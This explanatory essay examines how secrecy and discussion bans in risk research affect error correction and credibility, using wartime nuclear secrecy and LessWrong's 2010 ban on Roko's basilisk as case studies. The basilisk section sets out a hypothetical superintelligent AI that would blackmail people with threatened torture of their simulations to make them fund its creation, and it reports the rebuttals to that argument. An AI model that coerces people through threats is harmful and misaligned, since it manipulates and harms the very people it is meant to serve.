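# How secrecy and discussion bans affected error correction and credibility in risk research

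## What is suppressed, and how could that affect correction and trust?

Dual-use research produces results that people could use either to protect others or to harm them deliberately. For example, a study of how bird flu spreads between mammals can help a health agency watch for a pandemic, but it can also help someone who wants to start one. Researchers, journals, companies and governments have at times withheld such results or forbidden people to discuss them. Physicists did this with uranium fission in 1939, and AI companies did it with weaknesses in encryption in December 2026.

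Withholding results can prevent harm, but it can also interfere with error correction, the process by which other people find a mistake, demonstrate it and get the field to acknowledge it. It can also change a group's credibility, meaning how much outsiders believe its claims without checking them. Both matter in risk research because governments and the public act on warnings that they mostly cannot check.

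### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He deliberately left aside the harm that false information does. But people often have to decide whether to suppress a result before anyone else has checked it, and if the result is wrong, suppressing it may only keep others from correcting the mistake.

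Bostrom's paper distinguishes several ways in which information can be dangerous, and they call for different measures. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without further help; sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough to prompt a rival to pursue it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a potent possibility, even one already published, and so saves an adversary from having to search for it. Removing a gene sequence from a paper addresses the data hazard but does little about the idea hazard if the abstract still announces what the experiment achieved.

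Drawing attention to a danger can cause harm even when everyone means well. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) gave two examples in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Japan took the public repudiation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme.

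Trying to suppress something can also draw more attention to it, which is known as the Streisand effect. The writer Mike Masnick coined the term in 2005, after the singer Barbra Streisand had sued for $50 million over an aerial photograph of her house in a public archive of the California coast. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a book he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also warned that an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues thought late attempts at suppression were especially risky, because a public quarrel over whether a paper should have appeared also draws attention to it.

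### Five forms of suppression

Suppression seldom means that nobody can see the material. The forms differ mainly in who still can.

| Form | What it involves | Who can still see the material |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion ban | A forum, journal or authority forbids discussion of a subject | People who already know it, the moderators, and anyone beyond the rule's reach |
| Redaction | A result appears without the details that someone judged dangerous | Everyone sees the claim; the authors, editors and sometimes vetted colleagues see the details |
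| Staged release | A developer publishes weaker versions of a system first and stronger ones later, with checks between | Everyone sees the weaker version; the developer and any partners see the strongest |
| Restricted access | The holder lets only selected people use a system or see a result | The selected people, often under supervision |
| Nondisclosure by default | Research stays internal unless someone decides to publish it | Members of the organisation |

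Under nondisclosure by default, information stays private unless someone decides to release it, whereas the other forms require someone to decide to withhold it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI systems aligned with human interests, announced a nondisclosure-by-default policy in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018).

Redaction has a short history in biology. When Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) discussed a botulism finding that had just been published without its gene sequence, in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, they knew of no earlier redaction in the life sciences for security reasons. American policy partly explains this. Under a 1985 directive, as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes it, fundamental research was either open or classified,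 with nothing in between, and editors almost always published worrying papers in full. Some authors now redact on their own initiative. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much language models help people with little training in biology, reports aggregate results and omits operational details that could aid misuse.

Staged release and restricted access are more familiar from AI. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release from fully closed to fully open, with staged release near the closed end and downloadable models near the open end. Some people instead use "staged release" to mean making a single system more open over time. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing the papers and architecture first, then an interface for using the system, and only later the weights,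 the numbers that make up the trained model.

Restricted access lets the holder keep control of material after sharing it. In the version common in AI, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to the researcher Toby Shevlane, a controlled interface lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw permission. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) applies this approach to sensitive research done with AI, with access for trusted institutions through monitored cloud services after identity checks.

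Redaction can also be combined with restricted access for specialists. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that when American advisers asked for redactions in two bird flu papers, they wanted to keep the details from the public but not from people with a legitimate need to know. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends a similar arrangement as a general rule, with audit trails to record who viewed the details.

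### Which step each form blocks

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described the standard that secrecy and discussion bans depart from. One of his four norms is organised scepticism, which requires scientists to suspend judgment and examine beliefs by empirical and logical criteria, including beliefs that other institutions expect people to respect without question. Another norm treats findings as common property, and Merton called secrecy its "antithesis". He suggested that scrutiny by fellow experts, more than any special honesty among scientists, explained why fraud seemed so rare in science, but he did not measure this effect.

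Organised scepticism takes several steps. Someone outside the original group sees a claim, tests it and criticises it. The group responds, and then it or the rest of the field revises the claim. If any step fails, an error may go uncorrected.

Nondisclosure by default prevents outsiders from correcting a claim because they do not see it. Colleagues can still argue among themselves, but they are likely to share assumptions, and MIRI listed the loss of outside feedback among the drawbacks it expected. A discussion ban usually interferes at a later stage. Forum members may have read the claim and may privately think it wrong, but they cannot post criticism where other readers would find it. Copies of the original can then circulate elsewhere without a rebuttal.

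When a paper's key experimental details are redacted, readers can still see its claims and question its reasoning, but other laboratories cannot repeat the experiment. In the botulism case, other laboratories contradicted the finding once they had the bacterial strains. Leaving out references has a similar but milder effect. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately omits citations from one paragraph to avoid leading readers to hazards already in print, so a reader who doubts that paragraph has no sources to check.

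Staged release lets outsiders test a weaker version straight away, but they can't find faults that appear only in the strongest version until it is released, and reassuring results from the weaker one may not carry over. Restricted access can keep every step of correction working among a few people, but the holder chooses those people. Testers who could lose their access have a reason to be gentle, and those who aren't allowed to publish their evidence may find a fault but fail to convince anyone else.

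Openness does not guarantee correction. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on AI safety and alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is only a rough indication, because one person did the coding and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs up to 27.8%. Still, it is a reason not to blame secrecy for every mistake that lasted. Suppression prevents only the correction that would otherwise have happened, which may be little where hardly anyone checks published work.

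Credibility depends indirectly on the same steps. Merton observed that lay people often cannot tell genuine scientific claims from spurious ones, and that experts abuse their authority when control by qualified peers fails. Someone who cannot judge a virology paper can at least rely on other virologists having had the chance to check it. If they have not had that chance, the outsider has little to go on except the group's reputation. Bostrom thought outsiders in this position often have reason to be sceptical, because policies that restrict information have often served special interests. Navaie similarly worries that in AI safety an exception for information hazards can become "a cover for selective opacity" unless somebody settles who decides and by what criteria. Navaie proposes a named committee, a public log of each restriction and a date or condition for reviewing it.

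Holding back a dangerous result could also increase trust in a group by making it look responsible. *Inoculating science* argues that research depends on public confidence, which a disaster could destroy. Theory alone cannot establish which effect is larger.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several groups often hold the same result, or could soon find it, so it matters how many of them must agree before it is made public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when each of several well-meaning parties can act alone, someone will act more often than is good for everyone, because the party with the most optimistic estimate decides for all.

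Suppose ten well-meaning groups each hold a result that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. For N groups with an error rate of p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The same arithmetic applies when groups can block a harmless result. Suppose the result is safe and useful, each of the ten groups has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, and any one of them can veto publication. The chance of a mistaken suppression is again 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and treat it as formally the same problem with the sign reversed. The curse is therefore an argument against letting the most extreme judgment in a group decide, whether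 it favours publishing or silence, and not an argument for secrecy as such.

Bostrom and colleagues considered remedies including pooling the evidence, raising one's own threshold for acting, and voting. In theory, requiring six of the ten groups to vote for publication cuts the chance of releasing the harmful result from 40% to about three in a million. But that figure assumes the groups' errors are independent. If all ten make the same mistake because they rely on the same flawed analysis, the chance is 5% with or without a vote. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that pooling evidence is also difficult, because sharing the information may be the act in dispute. Groups that keep quiet may also not know who else has the result, or how many others there are.

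Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which parties in this position avoid acting or vetoing alone. They conceded that history does not clearly support the principle, since dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by ignoring their peers. Part of their answer was that people may remember the lone acts that turned out well and forget the more numerous ones that did not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its objection to the principle on their concession.

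### Why the evidence is skewed

The same doubt about memory applies to the whole history of suppression. To judge any case, we need to know what harm the suppression prevented or delayed, which errors survived because of it and for how long, and how outsiders' trust in the group changed. Each requires a comparison with what would have happened under openness, which nobody can observe. If an enemy never built a weapon, silence may have stopped them, or they may have lacked the money. An error that lasted two years in private might have lasted three in a journal that few people read.

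The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because successful secrecy is seldom visible and historians mostly study secrets that leaked, failed or expired. In a 2001 experiment, Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations added an immune-system gene, IL-4, to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. This raised the fear that someone might do the same to smallpox. The researchers published, and the dispute that followed is on record. Some people thought the paper should never have appeared, another group at the same institution thought the outcome was predictable and the experiment a mistake, and others credited the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues note that stories also circulated about other researchers who had thrown out their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result.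 If the stories are true, those results were successfully suppressed, and outsiders can't tell how many there were or whether they were correct.

Some hazardous work may escape notice because nobody recognises the hazard. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* cites many studies in which relatively few practising scientists were aware that their work could be destructive, which may be one reason reviewers flag so little of it. When secrecy is deliberate, outsiders at least know where to look. After MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, called the step useful "if only so that it generates data" on the consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

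These gaps bias the record in different directions. Leaks and failed bans are easy to find, which makes suppression look more futile than it probably is. Suppression also looks less harmful, because errors that never left a closed group are almost impossible to find.

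## Did secrecy among nuclear physicists hold back Germany and the Soviet Union?

Germany's nuclear project during the Second World War was closed to outsiders, but its mistakes became known because American investigators captured 394 of its secret reports. Historians can now read these reports alongside the letters of American physicists who had tried to keep their own results from Germany.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Germany, discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. If each split atom releases more than one neutron, those neutrons can split more atoms in a chain reaction, which could power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and feared that Germany would build such a bomb.

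### Szilard's campaign and Joliot's refusal

Szilard had asked for secrecy before, with little success. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and one or two other countries, according to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and, because he had patented it, suspected that he wanted money. They had some reason to doubt the idea, since nobody had yet discovered fission. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian told Katja Grace that the patent contained the beginnings of a good idea among a lot of wrong ones.

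After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried again. He approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would cable if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, so Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

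The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy, but he accepted a majority vote and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

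Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now". The official 1945 American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to the publication of a single letter, but Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years off. He expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. If a rival published first, his group might lose funding for nuclear power. The pact also lacked credibility because, as far as the French knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics were promoting it.

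A journalist made matters worse by wrongly reporting, in an American news release, that a team in Washington had already observed what the French had found. That team had seen only delayed neutrons, which fission fragments emit seconds later, in numbers too small to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained the difference by cable, but the French did not change their minds.

One group's refusal to withhold its results was enough to end the secrecy scheme, as the unilateralist's curse would suggest. On 22 April 1939 Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true average is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy.

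### Voluntary review in America

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act on secrecy. The only result was an admiral's suggestion, in April 1940, that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own long paper on reactors. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley had not connected their work with fission, and in June they published the first step of the process Turner had described.

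Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a voluntary review. He used his place on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed some as harmless and circulated the others only to a limited number of researchers, with a promise of eventual publication under the original date. Within weeks the review covered all American fission research, without government involvement. Bernstein gives an example in *Secrets*. The discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details appeared only after the war.

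Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's campaign had only modest success, but that it created the first serious system of security review among physicists. The system, which its founders had expected to be temporary, gradually became part of the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

Withholding Turner's paper did little to hold back Germany. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the same idea arose in Germany in July 1940, about two months after Turner had it. Scientists on the Soviet project learned of it only in 1943, from spies.

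### Two measurements of graphite

Neutrons from fission move too fast to split natural uranium efficiently. A natural uranium reactor therefore needs a moderator, a light material whose atoms slow the neutrons through collisions without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon that industry already made in bulk.

Graphite works only if it is extremely pure. Carbon's absorption cross section, which expresses an atom's chance of absorbing a neutron as an area, is about 3.2 millibarns (a millibarn is 10^-27 square centimetres). Boron, a common impurity in graphite, absorbs neutrons about 200,000 times as readily, so one boron atom per million carbon atoms raises the absorption by about a fifth.

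In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron-absorption cross section as 3.0 millibarns, which made a graphite reactor look feasible. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but he complied after George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, sided with Szilard.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested Siemens graphite, probably the purest carbon anyone produced in large quantities. They built a sphere of it 110 centimetres across and measured its diffusion length, which describes how far slow neutrons spread before the material absorbs them. They got 36 centimetres, but theory predicted 61. To see whether impurities explained the difference, they burned a sample and tested the ash. If they did, the ash should have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons, but it absorbed 7%.

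They concluded that carbon itself had an absorption cross-section of 7.5 millibarns, far more than the 3 that Werner Heisenberg had predicted. A colleague had calculated that at 7.8 millibarns a reactor would no longer multiply neutrons, and Bothe judged graphite unsuitable without enriched uranium. He missed that boron can escape as vapour when graphite burns, so the ash test underestimated how much boron the graphite contained.

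The German project turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart thought that if Fermi had published his figure, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". On this account, secrecy worked because it left a German error uncorrected.

### Did the error decide the matter?

The captured reports make this story doubtful. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) showed that German physicists knew about the boron problem before Bothe's experiment. Georg Joos had told the army in March 1940 that boron was the most dangerous impurity, and Bothe had read his report. Bothe discounted boron partly because a colleague's test of some graphite had not detected any. In April 1941, three months after Bothe's result, Wilhelm Hanle reported boron in the Siemens graphite and suggested that some of the boron had escaped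 during burning.

The Americans had almost the same argument. In January 1941 Fermi burned some graphite and found less than half the absorption that its measured boron content implied. Szilard wrote to Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the manufacturer National Carbon, suggesting that boron had escaped as vapour. MacPherson replied that any such loss would be small and saw no point in further tests.

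Fermi's secret figure was unreliable. It was close to the true value for pure carbon, but he had tested commercial graphite containing boron, which should have given a higher number. Park and colleagues attribute the low result to flaws in the experiment. The American project revised the figure only in 1942, when a repeat measurement gave 4.9.

They also recalculated the wartime results with modern data. Both sides had relied on a 1935 Columbia measurement of how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which was too low. A more accurate measurement from Cambridge had also been published, so secrecy cannot explain that mistake.

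| Material | Absorption as calculated at the time (millibarns) | Recalculated (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| American graphite from purer coke, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| The same, with extra heating, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Germany, 1941); 4.9 (America, 1942) | 3.2 |

Bothe was roughly right about the graphite he had, though wrong about carbon. The American advantage came mostly from an unusually pure petroleum coke found in Pennsylvania. Extra heating helped less because it removes metals but not boron. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry needed all the coke it could get.

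The army also knew about the error when it made its decision. In its February 1942 review, it noted the boron and said that carbon's true absorption was probably lower than Bothe's figure. It rejected graphite anyway because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. By then the war was going badly and the army wanted only projects certain to yield an application soon, and it handed the work to a civilian ministry.

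Heisenberg nevertheless blamed Bothe's experiment as late as 1967. The historian Mark Walker had already challenged people who accepted Heisenberg's account uncritically, and Park and colleagues make a strong case that materials and priorities decided the matter in 1942. The case is weaker for 1941. If the Americans had published a figure, Bothe might have looked for boron sooner, and in 1947 a former Siemens director told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied purer graphite for research at any time. Park and colleagues suspect that the director meant graphite purified by extra heating, which would have left the boron in place.

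Publication might not have helped the Germans much either. According to Ord, Soviet physicists correctly worked out graphite's value as a moderator and published it in the *Physical Review* in 1940, apparently without the Germans noticing. (Ord also repeats the older claim that the Germans never discovered their mistake, which Hanle's reports contradict.)

Secrecy about reactor design may have mattered more than the graphite figure. Szilard realised in July 1939 that the best arrangement was a lattice of uranium lumps inside the moderator. German physicists mostly tested alternating layers and did not try a lattice until February 1945. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures and wrongly concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium. They corrected this mistake only after their spies' reports in 1943.

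In the study that MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises, Grace judged that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. In *The German Uranium Project* (2000), Bethe argued that the German physicists were trying to generate power and were not working on a bomb.

### What Flerov read into the silence

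Soviet scientists first learned about fission from open journals. In his February 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov drew on recent papers, most of them from abroad, to argue for military work on fission. But after Germany invaded that June, most Soviet physicists switched to other war work and nuclear research stopped.

Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, wanted to restart Soviet nuclear research. He noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics and inferred that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet one.

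Flerov was right, but the missing papers alone didn't prove it, since American physicists could have been busy with radar, just as Soviet physicists had dropped nuclear physics for more urgent work. But the censorship was hardly hidden. TIME reported during the war that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

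Flerov's letter probably did not change Soviet policy. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. Soviet intelligence had by then obtained the Maud report, in which a British committee judged a bomb feasible. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, likewise trace the Kremlin's new interest to intelligence reports that began shortly after the German invasion. The head of the secret police feared that these reports were disinformation. Flerov's inference may have made them easier to believe, but this is a guess.

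A deletion from the Smyth Report gave the Soviet project more specific help in 1945. The report's first release contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can stall a reactor. The Americans removed that sentence from the second release. Ord recounts that Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. Outsiders in December 2026 similarly searched official guidance for clues to an undisclosed flaw in encryption.

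### What secrecy cost the physicists

Secrecy kept results from allies as well. British physicists did not have Fermi's graphite figure, and they followed colleagues who had escaped from France in preferring heavy water. They had also made a faulty graphite measurement, which the Americans later corrected.

The Americans missed British results in turn. For two years they had not considered a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, the kind that would work. In 1941 the British sent the Maud report, which explained why a bomb was feasible, but Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, filed it without showing it to the scientists. They learned its conclusions only when Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British project, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Briggs's poor management was probably the main cause of the delay, but he could not have kept the results from the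 scientists if they had been published in a journal.

Junior physicists also gave up publications they needed for their careers. Anderson held back his doctoral thesis when it was already in proof. Szilard suggested extra pay for physicists who were not yet well known, but the uranium committee remained almost inactive.

In Germany, secrecy slowed correction inside the project. The army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's boron results directly. When he published his measurement in 1944, he still gave 6.4 millibarns for pure carbon, twice the true value, and mentioned only a "small possibility" that the ash test had missed some impurities.

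## What did LessWrong's ban on Roko's basilisk do?

Corrections also failed to reach readers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. In July 2010 its founder, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted a strange argument about a future AI, along with the comments that rebutted it. He then banned the subject for about five years.

### The argument

A member who posted as Roko shared a hope common on the forum that people would one day build a superintelligent AI that acts for humanity's good. Yudkowsky had proposed giving such an AI the goal of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. About 150,000 people die every day, so if the AI could prevent such deaths, building it sooner would save many lives. Roko suggested that the AI might therefore punish people who had known how much was at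 stake and had not given all the money they could, because people who expected this punishment would give more now.

The argument later became known as the "basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with its stare. By Roko's reasoning, people who have thought about the argument are most at risk, because a threat cannot influence someone who has never considered it.

The argument depends on several premises. The AI must be willing to torture some people if that saves enough others. It must be able to punish people who may be long dead, by simulating them, and those people must care about their simulations as they care about themselves. The threat must also influence people before the AI exists.

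The main objection is to that last premise. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help. Torturing them would use up resources without changing what they did, so the AI would gain nothing by it. Anyone who works this out in advance has no reason to fear the threat.

Roko tried to get around this with timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had invented to deal with puzzles such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard theory recommends defecting. But both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player who faces an exact copy of themselves knows that the copy will make the same choice, even though neither choice causes the other. They will either both cooperate or both defect, so cooperating is better. Roko applied this reasoning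 across time. If a person could predict the AI's reasoning accurately, and the AI could work out how that person would respond, a policy of punishment might influence the person before the AI existed.

Yudkowsky thought this failed too, because nobody knows nearly enough about a future AI to predict its reasoning in that way. The AI would also do best if people believed the threat and it then didn't bother to carry it out, so they have little reason to expect it to follow through. There is also no point in threatening someone who firmly ignores blackmail. He added that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI.

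Roko thought the danger of such threats was a reason to give this AI a different goal, and he was not urging people to build it. When another member objected that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

### How the ban began and ended

Roko posted the argument on 23 July 2010. Yudkowsky replied by calling him an idiot and told readers, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them. He deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours, according to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, which is often critical of LessWrong. He wrote in his notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case".

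Roko deleted his other posts and left. He returned briefly a few months later and wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to the argument.

Moderators kept removing comments about the subject, sometimes leaving pages full of "comment deleted" markers. One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time they saw a moderator censor a post. The emails were meant to encourage harmful regulation and so make a global catastrophe slightly more likely. Yudkowsky did not give in, and he advised the same response to threats from future AIs.

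The ban ended in October 2015. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger (2015) told members they could discuss the subject again and pointed them to a new page on LessWrong's wiki.

### Yudkowsky's reasons

In his first reply, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for the ban. He wanted to spare people nightmares, and Roko had written in his post that one person at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had already had them. He also wanted to avoid giving future superintelligences a motive to carry out their threats, although he doubted that anyone knew enough to give them one. He later explained that he had never thought Roko's version was correct, but had feared that some unknown variant might work. Bensinger adds that Yudkowsky was outraged that Roko had published something Roko himself believed would put readers at risk of torture.

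Yudkowsky thought the argument should be deleted even if it was implausible, because he saw no benefit in reading it that would justify even a small chance of harm. He was also wary of rebuttals, because explaining why a hazardous idea fails might show someone how to repair it.

But discussion could have helped AI designers, who would want to know if a design could lead to blackmail. One commenter on Bensinger's post argued that LessWrong was the main forum for AI safety at the time, and so the right place to examine such a flaw. Bensinger replied that people should first discuss a real hazard in private, and that if the argument was safe to discuss, it was also too weak to be important. The commenter doubted that any private channel reached everyone who might build such an AI. Bensinger's reply also overlooks readers who were already frightened. Even if AI designers had nothing to learn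 from a weak argument, those readers still needed to know why it was weak.

Yudkowsky later admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he should have made clear that his anger did not mean he thought Roko was right. RationalWiki quotes him calling the removal of the post "a huge mistake". He still held that people should not post potential information hazards on the internet.

Bensinger thought the ban was a bad strategy whether or not the danger was real. In his view, if someone might have repaired the argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it with a public scolding, and if nobody could, banning it for years was a poor way to teach people to take real hazards seriously.

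### The rebuttals that disappeared

According to RationalWiki, the deleted discussions were full of counterarguments, so people who were seriously worried lost much of their access to rebuttals. After RationalWiki mentioned the basilisk in its article on LessWrong, its editors began receiving emails from distressed LessWrong readers who wanted help with an idea they could not discuss on their own forum. The editors wrote a separate article for them, with a long list of rebuttals and advice on finding a therapist. Some correction therefore continued, but on a site whose editors mocked LessWrong and did not fully understand the argument.

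Outsiders also came to believe that LessWrong's members accepted the argument. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous RationalWiki editor wrote that Yudkowsky's reaction showed the members believed in the danger. In July 2014 the writer David Auerbach described them in the magazine Slate as "freaked out by Roko's Basilisk". Bensinger complained that Auerbach had not shown how many members believed the argument, if any did. He put much of the blame on the ban, which had left members little opportunity to explain their views.

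Members had noticed the problem before the ban ended. After the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in November 2014, one member proposed a page on what members "actually think" about it, and noted that RationalWiki's article was at the top of Google's results (in the thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*). LessWrong still had no comparable page more than four years after the deletion.

The outsiders were not entirely wrong. Most commenters had rejected Roko's argument, but some complained that merely reading it had put them at greater risk. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* later gave some figures, from a survey that ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and had 3,083 respondents. About half of them answered whether the argument was correct:

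| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75 | 5.1% |
| Correct, but its conclusions do not apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| Not correct | 1,055 | 71.8% |

Eight of the 75 people who called Roko's basilisk correct had also said they did not know what it was. A large majority rejected the argument, but a noticeable minority thought it had some merit. One commenter on Bensinger's post argued that critics would have been right to say members found the basilisk plausible, but wrong to say they believed it.

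Another mistake reversed Roko's conclusion. RationalWiki introduced his argument as a reason to support or fund work on such an AI, and other outlets repeated this. Bensinger traced the confusion to a slip in logic. The claim "if we build this AI, it will torture people who did not help" can be a reason to help build it or a reason not to build it, and Roko meant the second. A 2021 copy of RationalWiki's article still has the wrong version near the top, though much further down it explains that Roko was partly trying to point out a flaw in Yudkowsky's proposal.

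Critics also suspected that MIRI profited from people's fear. Bensinger knew of no case in which anyone had used the argument to raise money. In the 2016 survey, people who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI. But they gave only about 5% of the total, roughly in line with their share of respondents, and they may have been more likely to donate because they were more worried about AI in general.

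### Did the ban protect anyone?

At the time of the ban, the only public evidence of distress was Roko's report that one person had nightmares and Yudkowsky's reference to "at least some readers". Slate later wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, several users had nightmares and came close to breakdown, and *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* repeats this claim. The emails to RationalWiki suggest that more than one person needed help, but its article does not say how many people wrote.

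The 2016 survey has the best available numbers on anxiety about the basilisk. Of about 1,600 respondents, 8.8% had felt such anxiety, and another 11.8% had felt it only because they worried about everything. When asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 93 of 1,518 people said a day or more. Thirteen of these had worried for at least a month, including four who had worried for years. Anxiety about the basilisk was considerably more common among people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

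The analysis reports that 93.8% of those who had worried did so for an hour or less. This figure mistakenly includes people who had never worried. Excluding them lowers it to 88%.

Lasting distress was therefore rare but probably real. The survey cannot show whether the ban reduced it, because respondents chose to take part and answered almost six years after the post, when the ban was already over. People who left the community because the idea upset them may never have seen the survey. Some people who worried may have heard of the basilisk only because the ban made it famous.

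The ban may have limited the number of people who read the argument at first. The name "Roko's basilisk" appeared in early 2011 but did not start trending on Google until late 2012. By 2016, only about a fifth of those who said where they had read the argument named Roko's post on LessWrong. Almost as many named RationalWiki, and others had come across it on Reddit, in the news or by word of mouth.

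Many people cite the episode as an example of the Streisand effect. The best evidence for this is a rough comparison in RationalWiki's article. Members had often posted silly extrapolations of the forum's ideas, and other members had downvoted almost all of them and moved on. Without the ban, Roko's post might have faded in the same way. But its claim that a future AI might torture its readers also made a better story than most forum posts. The television comedy *Silicon Valley* used it, and The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes how a pun on the name connected the businessman with the musician. The ban is unlikely to have caused all this interest, and one episode can't show how much it did cause. Estimating that would take experiments on censorship and attention.

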